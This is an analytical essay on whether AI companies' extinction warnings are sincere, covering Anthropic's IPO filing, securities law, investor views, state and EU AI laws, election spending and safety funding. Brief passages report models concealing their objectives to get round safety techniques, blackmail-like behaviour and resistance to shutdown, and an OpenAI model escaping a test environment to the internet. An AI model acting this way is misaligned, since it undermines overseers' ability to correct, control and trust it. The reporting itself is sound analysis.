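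Headlines about Anthropic's SEC filing quoted its phrase that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The full sentence, printed in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), is more guarded. Anthropic told investors that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and by outside researchers and policymakers, that sufficiently advanced systems could pose such risks if they lacked appropriate safeguards. It presented these as other people's worries and gave no probability. Mowshowitz noticed the passive voice, and complained that the company treats alignment as a mostly ordinary engineering problem because it wants a grand mission and also wants to sound like a normal business. Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, was more direct with the public. In a September post quoted by the news site The State of AI, he wrote that he and his colleagues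 "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

Other passages are more concrete. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out the company's admission that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. The models have also become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic expects that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. The company also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident. Mills adds that it disclosed behaviour resembling blackmail in its own and other AI models, including attempts to resist being shut down.

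The filing deserves more trust than an interview because investors can sue more easily if it misleads them. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can recover their losses if the registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one it needed to include. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, while its directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability only by showing that they took reasonable care. In principle, damages can reach the full price the public paid. An investor who felt misled by a podcast would generally have to prove intent, which is much harder. The State of AI made a similar point before the filing came out: Anthropic had for years been able to talk about existential risk with little consequence, and now its officers and directors would have to put their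 names to it.

The same law encourages companies to warn too much. Leaving out a risk that later comes true can be ruinous, while listing one that never does only adds a paragraph. Courts are also more lenient about a failed optimistic forecast if the company published specific warnings with it. A careful lawyer would therefore include a sentence on extinction if she thought the chance was 20%, and probably also if she thought the idea was silly but knew that the company's staff had been talking about it on X. In the terms of the earlier illustration, that sentence has a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

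The prospectus's statements about what has already happened are better evidence than its warnings about the future. A lawyer is unlikely to invent an episode of blackmail-like behaviour or a model that hides its objectives, because a false statement of fact creates liability and an embarrassing one puts off customers. The prospectus is therefore quite good evidence that Anthropic's present models misbehave in the ways the company describes, but weak evidence about whether future models could kill everyone.

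If warnings of extinction help to sell shares, they should appear in the parts of the document written to attract buyers. The evidence there is mixed. In the introduction, the company promises faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases. In a letter to prospective shareholders, however, the founders wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and they presented the company as a way to avoid AI's dangers. They were using the danger as proof of AI's power, as Serazio and Korosec describe, but they put it very mildly and did not mention deaths.

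OpenAI's filing would be the obvious comparison, but it is not yet public. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company submitted a draft confidentially in June 2026. OpenAI now plans to list in 2027. When the filing appears, the part to read first will be the letter or summary at the front, where lawyers have less reason to insist on pessimism.

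### What investors said

In the week of Coxon's resignation, Axios asked investors and analysts about the warnings and got conflicting answers, which it reported in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, said that investors don't care about an AI apocalypse and that the end of civilisation "isn't necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings".

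Mandeep Singh, head of technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, also thought investors were focused mainly on revenue, but he saw the attention as useful, saying "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". (An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public, and the roadshow is the series of meetings where it pitches them to investors.) The article also describes how the warnings could raise profits. If AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves, even if they might otherwise have postponed the purchase.

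That mechanism is the most specific account of how fear might turn into revenue, and it is plausible for some dangers. A bank that fears AI-assisted hackers may well buy an AI model to find its own weak points before they do. The mechanism works less well for extinction, because no bank can buy a product that protects it from a superintelligence. If the mechanism works, a company that wanted to profit from it would warn about cyberattacks but not extinction.

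The investor Paul Kedrosky said some of his peers feared that warnings about AI could backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in AI companies, which would dilute other shareholders' stakes. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about an ordinary failure with financial consequences, like the faulty update that wiped out much of the security company CrowdStrike's market value. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because it is a public benefit corporation, legally required to weigh humanity's long-term benefit against its shareholders' interests.

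These four people are a small sample, and none of them reported a measured effect, but they are the audience the warnings are supposed to impress. One called the attention helpful, one said the subject doesn't come up, and two talked about other risks or political trouble. The claim that warnings of doom obviously appeal to Wall Street goes further than anything these four said.

### What the share price can show

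*Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion. It was the largest initial public offering in history. The stock opened at $111.50 on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. It closed that day at $97.17, about 17% above the offer price. Amodei did not soften his message for the occasion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that before ringing the opening bell, he said AI would go very differently if people were "obsessed with safety".

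The company that warns most about AI made the biggest share sale ever, but its share price has since moved both down and up. The shares fell 8.5% on their second day, during a general retreat from AI stocks (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*). By 24 November they had closed at $81.91, below the offer price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). On 4 December they rose 11% to $91.88 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*). Anyone who credits the warnings with the 17% gain should also blame them for the loss that wiped it out within the week.

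Many other things moved the price. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Growth like that would attract buyers in any industry. American share indexes stood at seven-month lows on the day of the listing. According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026), investors also treated the stock as a stand-in for AI companies in general, so its price reflected their mood about the whole industry. Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, and if he is right, the companies have little need to frighten people into buying.

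The deeper difficulty is the lack of a second Anthropic, with the same models and revenue but an optimistic chief executive, for comparison. Economists get round this problem with an event study, which measures how far a company's shares move in the hours after surprising news and subtracts the movement of similar companies' shares. The September warnings came too early for this method because the shares were not yet trading, and by November every buyer had heard them. The effect of Amodei's 30 November essay, which urged a "speed limit" on AI development, is also hard to isolate, because the same essay announced that Anthropic's next model would be late, which is bad news for shareholders regardless of the warning, and OpenAI published its own warning within hours.

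The listing shows how much money is at stake for the people giving the warnings. Anthropic's seven founders plan to donate 80% of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the offer price. That would leave them about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. The pledge makes greed a less complete explanation of their warnings, but they still have an interest in the company's success, because $4 billion is a lot of money and people may want a company to succeed for reasons other than wealth.

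### Promises to slow down

If the warnings are sincere, companies should sometimes give something up because of them. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy it adopted in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. The Center for AI Safety and the other critics who called Anthropic unsafe in November held this decision against it.

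The reasoning may be correct, but it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic had competitors and made the promise anyway. By 2026, keeping the promise had become expensive. A commitment that might halt the company's main product would also have been awkward to explain to people buying its shares. This doesn't prove that the coming share sale drove the decision, but it is the best single piece of evidence for critics who say that the company becomes less cautious when caution conflicts with growth.

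Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted its draft S-1. Days later it published a post suggesting that the world might benefit from a slowdown in AI development, provided that its peers worldwide agreed and the agreement could be enforced. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) discussed the post alongside the old charge of "doom marketing". The post would be odd marketing, since a company about to sell shares was proposing to restrict the AI development that made them valuable. But the proposal committed Anthropic to nothing until the other companies agreed, and nobody expected every frontier company in the United States and China to do so that summer.

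The prospectus confirmed that position. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also found that its core business plan is to "close the loop", or use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Coxon accused the companies of racing towards this process, known as recursive self-improvement. Five weeks after the filing became public, Amodei gave it as the main reason for his speed limit. A company can believe both that self-improving AI is dangerous and that it must get there first. But investors read that the business depends on self-improving AI, while the public read that everyone should approach it slowly, so a person who saw only one of the two documents would misjudge the company.

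The essay of 30 November did announce a delay that costs Anthropic money. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company was postponing the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mostly to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. He said no particular incident had forced the delay. Rivals can use those weeks, and Anthropic now has public shareholders who may resent the delay, so this is better evidence of belief than anything in the June post. But outsiders can't check whether the model would have been ready in November anyway.

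OpenAI's conduct is similarly mixed. It paused training in September, but only after one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet. In the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*, also dated 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Altman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, but he did not name a level of capability at which the company would stop.

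Amodei said Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. He acknowledged that he had previously called for 60 days.

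## Effects on law and public attention

The warnings reach lawmakers as well as investors. Bills, election filings and experiments offer some evidence about whether the warnings lead to rules that favour the largest AI companies, and whether they divert attention from present harms.

### How a safety rule can protect a large company

Safety rules can lead to regulatory capture because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to test its models, hire auditors and file reports, at a cost of $5 million a year regardless of size. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. A licensing requirement can hurt the start-up even more, because the start-up can't sell anything while it waits for approval. The large company is also likely to have people who can influence which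 tests the agency requires, and they will favour tests the company already runs.

If the law instead applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the start-up pays nothing, and the smallest company that has to comply pays 1% of its revenue. Checking whom a law exempts can therefore help test a suspicion of capture.

Even a generous threshold doesn't fully protect start-ups. Many build on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If a law makes the large company that trained such a model liable for other people's misuse of it, that company may stop releasing its models, which would hurt start-ups even though the law exempts them. A start-up that hopes to compete at the frontier will also have to cross the threshold eventually.

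None of this makes regulation hopeless. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) repeats computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. It adds that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is limited, though, because a restaurant doesn't need billions of dollars' worth of chips to open, and the AI industry, with only a handful of leading firms, has less competition to lose.

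The hype critique depends on a form of regulatory capture in which companies use fear to obtain rules that suit them. In a simpler form, an industry persuades the government not to regulate it.

### What the companies backed and what they fought

Altman came closest to that in May 2023, when he asked senators for a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability. He said the rules shouldn't burden smaller companies, but he didn't give a threshold. Congress never created the agency, and two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

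TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 for lighter rules, asking them not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. A company that wanted a burdensome law to protect it from smaller rivals would have welcomed that classification.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its strictest requirements for general-purpose models on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Only a few companies had models that large when negotiators agreed on the text. Mistral, a much smaller French developer, still fought the rules for such models, which gives some support to the theory of capture. But Mistral hoped to build frontier models itself, so it was defending its own plans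 more than the interests of small companies in general.

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required safety testing for models that cost more than $100 million to develop. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm a16z opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one that greatly narrowed the state's power to sue a developer before any harm occurred. After the legislature made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That objection is the opposite of the usual worry about regulatory capture,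 which is that rules will burden small developers.

Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill and called it "a solid path" towards thoughtful AI governance. Amodei told KQED that the earlier bill's precise tests would have quickly gone out of date, and that he liked the distinction between large and small companies because Anthropic didn't want to "even just be accused of stifling competition". According to The Decoder, no other major AI company openly backed SB 53, and OpenAI reportedly tried to pressure the bill's supporters with legal threats.

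New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to weaken the reporting requirements and cut the penalties before she signed it. The threshold in the final law matches California's.

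| Proposal or law | Size threshold | Who wanted it and who didn't | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's federal licence | A level of capability he didn't specify | OpenAI proposed it in 2023; by 2025 Altman opposed approval before release | Congress didn't act |
| EU AI Act, strictest rules for models | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Mistral opposed them; OpenAI lobbied for a lighter Act | In force |
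| California SB 1047 | More than $100 million to train a model | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave cautious support after amendments | Newsom vetoed it |
| California SB 53 | More than $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Anthropic backed it | Law |
| New York RAISE Act | First $100 million in training costs, then $500 million in revenue | Industry donors fought the early version and accepted the final one | Law |

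Both American laws spare small companies and cost large ones little, since the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. Most of the companies, including Anthropic in the case of SB 1047, pushed for weaker rules than lawmakers first proposed. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were using fear to obtain heavy regulation.

They had more to gain from federal pre-emption, a national law that overrides state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to agree. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed pre-empting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The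 House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do".

By September senators were negotiating a broader bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Fear of catastrophe could plausibly hurt people with more ordinary complaints this way. If the final text overrode state laws on bias or deepfakes in exchange for federal power over the most dangerous models, people would lose those laws' protection against present harms.

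### The accusation against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was answering a post by the company's co-founder Jack Clark, and he added that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" and that this frenzy was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" because the company agreed with the administration on many subjects, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

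A week later Amodei (2025) published a longer reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He wrote that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that he would prefer a national standard to a patchwork of state laws. 404 Media thought the statement was meant to calm investors, who were watching a senior official attack the company. That may well be true, but the law exempts smaller companies whatever his motive was.

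Amodei has the stronger argument on SB 53. He slightly overstated the exemption, since a smaller company still has some lighter duties if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but few small companies can afford to do that. Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $7 billion when he wrote, fourteen times the threshold, so the company was asking for a law that applied to itself. The charge that Anthropic was principally responsible for state regulation is even weaker. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, and many dealt with matters like deepfakes, which Anthropic's warnings hardly cover.

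Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026 and said an AI regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval, like drivers at a Department of Motor Vehicles. According to Kahn, Amodei answered that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.

By then, however, Anthropic wanted much more than published safety protocols. In a July post, Anthropic (2026) argued that frontier developers should have to submit dangerous models to independent evaluation, and that governments should be able to slow or block their deployment. These proposals are closer to Altman's licence than to SB 53. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August, could easily pay for the evaluations. A company new to the frontier might find them much harder to afford, and would lose more from a delay. The theory of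 capture is therefore more plausible for Anthropic's 2026 proposals than for the law Sacks complained about.

The same post calls for tighter export controls on advanced chips and for measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Those rules would burden Anthropic's rivals, mainly in China, and cost Anthropic very little, so a company seeking only commercial advantage would ask for something similar. The national security case for them may still be right, and Amodei said in a 2025 statement that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. But the company's safety argument and its commercial interest overlap much more here than in California.

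### Money in the 2026 elections

Political donations are useful evidence of which laws people want because donating costs them money. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

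A rival network called Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, followed a few months later. Its non-profit parent, Public First Action, said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic has given it $40 million in two donations, the second in July.

Anthropic says the group can't use either donation to influence an election. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* found that neither side disclosed this restriction at first, while prominent news articles indicated that the money would fund super PACs. Even with this restriction, a group that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other money on candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei himself gave $1 million to the network.

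The totals are uncertain. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but Citation Needed found $80.8 million in the election filings of the group's super PACs. Some of the difference may be pledges, or money held by an affiliated non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors.

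The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had helped write the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune put the total, including other groups that favour AI safety, at $27 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and promised on election night not to take direction from either company.

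Leading the Future says it supports the RAISE Act as Hochul signed it. According to CNBC, it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stricter version. CNBC also found that the two networks disagree less than their advertising implies. Both accept some safeguards, and Brad Carson, who runs Public First Action, would accept pre-emption if Congress first passed a comprehensive federal law.

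It isn't clear that the money had much effect. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were already likely to win, and they won 25 of the 26 primaries held by July. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Stan reports that in November, most of the Republicans whom either side had backed in the closest races lost.

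Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the combined donations of AI companies and their leaders at more than $180 million, and treats them as a single effort to buy favourable policy. That total is a fair measure of how much political access a few rich people can afford, but it combines donors who want different laws, so it is a poor measure of how far companies use fear to obtain regulation. The largest individual donors in the filings gave money to promote lighter regulation, including Brockman, who later co-wrote OpenAI's November 2026 call for limits on superintelligence. Anthropic was the only frontier company that both warned loudly and paid to promote stricter rules, so the theory that companies use fear to obtain regulation fits Anthropic fairly well but fits the rest of the industry badly.

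### Whether extinction pushed present harms out of the law

The warnings could take up policymakers' attention even if no company gains from the rules they write. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making. Cigarette companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI companies, he argues, use a new tactic: they draw attention to a much larger future danger, so that discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and only the companies seem able to control what they have made. He thinks executives probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it, without needing a secret meeting to plan it.

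Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly the timing of events. He writes that official documents from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 never listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in a speech, then praised the voluntary rules that companies had accepted in America. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

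The part about 2023 is largely right. The subject became much more prominent that year, though governments had discussed it before. *Big bang, low bar* also describes how it reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023, and quotes a *Nature* editorial calling for an end to talk of tomorrow's doomsday. A White House report of October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, had already described a scenario in which superintelligent machines escape human control and humanity dies out, and advised that such fears should have little effect on current policy. Britain's national AI strategy of 2021 said that the government took the long-term risk of misaligned general AI seriously.

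The dates fit the AI Act less well. Three months after von der Leyen's speech, negotiators agreed on a law that banned some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and regulated high-risk ones, such as choosing whom to hire. They let some developers avoid the high-risk category, but they also added the duties for the most powerful models, so worry about future dangers expanded the law. France, Germany and Italy led the main attempt to weaken it that autumn. To protect European companies, they wanted codes of conduct to replace the binding rules for general-purpose models, which were the rules closest to the extinction debate.

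The Commission did later propose, in November 2025, to postpone the high-risk rules, by as much as 16 months for uses such as hiring. That was 26 months after the speech, and several other causes had appeared in the meantime. In his September 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi blamed regulation for holding back the continent's technology companies. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late.

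American pressure also grew. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned Europe against excessive regulation. That August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. These people wanted less regulation of every kind, and their position did not depend on fears of extinction, which most of them dismiss.

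The 2025 proposal postponed protections against present harms and left the duties for the most powerful models mostly unchanged. This favours Kayser-Bril, since we would expect it if fear of the future had changed Europe's priorities. The simpler explanation is that the duties for powerful models had already taken effect in August 2025, whereas the high-risk rules hadn't started and still lacked their standards. Kayser-Bril is also right to be suspicious of Musk, who registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the letter asking for a pause.

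Lawmakers elsewhere kept passing rules on present harms. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, as well as safety tests for the largest models. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. By the middle of 2026 it had still passed no law aimed at the risk of extinction. A committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts.

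The AI summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is better evidence of diversion. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with extreme dangers, and the fourth covered subjects ranging from elections to human rights. The organisers said that other international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation. A critic can reasonably reply that heads of government attended this summit and not those bodies' meetings.

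So the strong version of the argument, that attention to extinction displaced present harms in law, doesn't match what legislatures did. A weaker version may still be true, because legislatures might have passed more or better laws on present harms without the warnings. Counting the laws that passed can't rule that out.

### What headlines do to public worry

Public opinion is easier to study because researchers can run experiments on it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about harms that already exist. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick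 out flattering results afterwards.

Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias, and a third about benefits. The texts were real news items that had been rewritten with ChatGPT in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ between groups in content but not tone. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

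The headlines about catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment they raised the belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points, though the evidence for this effect was weaker when Hoes and Gilardi tried to replicate it. People in every group thought AI was both more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes and more likely to cause them.

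One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so a few would probably look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the P-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the third and largest experiment, the estimated effect was slightly positive. The drop was most likely a fluke, but someone who believes that warnings about catastrophe divert attention from present harms could fairly ask for another test of that outcome.

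The experiment is good evidence against the claim that people have a fixed amount of worry and a story about extinction uses it up. It is much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants read five short items and answered questions immediately, whereas the public has had years of coverage. Participants could also give both kinds of danger a high rating, but a Senate committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on hiring software, and an editor has limited space on the front page.

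*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction. It accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

To settle that, someone would have to count hearings, articles and research grants over several years and estimate how many there would have been without the warnings. The funding evidence from the first year is at least mildly reassuring. In November 2023, after six months of headlines about extinction, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work that focuses largely on present harms.

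Longer exposure to the argument that AI could cause human extinction can change people's views, at least among those who choose to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered the same survey questions before and after the event.

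Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the rest didn't change them. Those who knew only a little about the subject changed their views most. Nine of these 15 people became more worried and none became less worried. Of the ten self-described experts, two became less worried and none became more worried.

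The audience was unusual in that 93% agreed, before Soares spoke, that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 poll that used the same sentence. The study had no control group, the speaker and the moderator wrote it, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. The study also didn't measure concern about present harms, so it can't show whether the extra worry about extinction replaced any of that concern.

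Voters have meanwhile paid a lot of attention to present harms. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life. In November 2026, after two months in which extinction was almost constantly in the news, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

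## Funding, networks and surveys of the experts who warn

Gebru and Torres, like many of Trump's allies, say that the fear of extinction belongs to a small circle with peculiar beliefs. If they are right, the warnings count for less than their number suggests, as with the ten colleagues in the earlier illustration. But if researchers outside the circle have come to the same worry, the circle's influence can't fully explain it.

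### Who pays for AI safety research

Most of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It grew out of a partnership between their foundation, Good Ventures, and GiveWell, a charity evaluator at the centre of effective altruism. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published by Coefficient Giving, reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, well above the roughly $200 million that ten American foundations promised in 2023 for work largely on present harms.

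Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for grant seekers, lists 13 funders with estimates of what each gives. By those estimates, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the total in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. The figures are rough, since many are guesses and some grants appear under two funders. Coefficient's share is falling partly because the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is expected to give $250 million. The *Bulletin* notes that, apart from that foundation, the big funders have been in the field for a long time and few newly converted donors have joined them. Coefficient has described its share of the funding as concentrated and invited other donors to correct its blind spots.

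The smaller funds overlap with the large one. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, was the first donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz became the second in 2026. Both men also put money into Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. Its evaluators include Yudkowsky, Soares, Mowshowitz and the blogger Scott Alexander. All four are prominent among the rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's online essays about clear thinking. So some of the people who popularised the argument that AI could kill everyone now help decide who gets funding to work on that risk.

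Several of these donors also had a stake in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large investment round, announced in May 2021. Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and a Swiss non-profit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested. Schmidt's philanthropy and the Swiss non-profit, now called Macroscopic, are both on Manifund's list. Some of the biggest donors to AI safety therefore bought into an AI company years before its shares became enormously valuable. This is one of the strongest points available to critics who suspect that warnings serve the people behind them.

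Their funding priorities fit that suspicion less well. Tallinn's include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, none of which would obviously benefit shareholders in AI companies. Manifund also reports that in October 2026 Coefficient announced a policy for its investments in AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it and Good Ventures will give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in companies affected by the policies they fund. The announcement came more than five years after Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, but it suggests that Coefficient takes the conflict of interest seriously.

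Shared funding can mean that donors buy opinions or that they find people who already hold them. The second explanation fits the history better, at least for the founders of the movement. Yudkowsky was warning about superhuman AI in the early 2000s, and Bostrom's book came out before Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority. Even so, grants determine which views people can work on full time. A few donors can increase the amount of research on catastrophic risk without persuading anyone, so that amount is a poor guide to how many scientists worry about it.

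### Staff ties and the policy fellowships

The personal ties are as close as the financial ones. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2017 when his organisation gave the company $30 million. The grant announcement disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Paul Christiano and her brother Dario, both OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis later founded Anthropic, which Karnofsky joined in 2025. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

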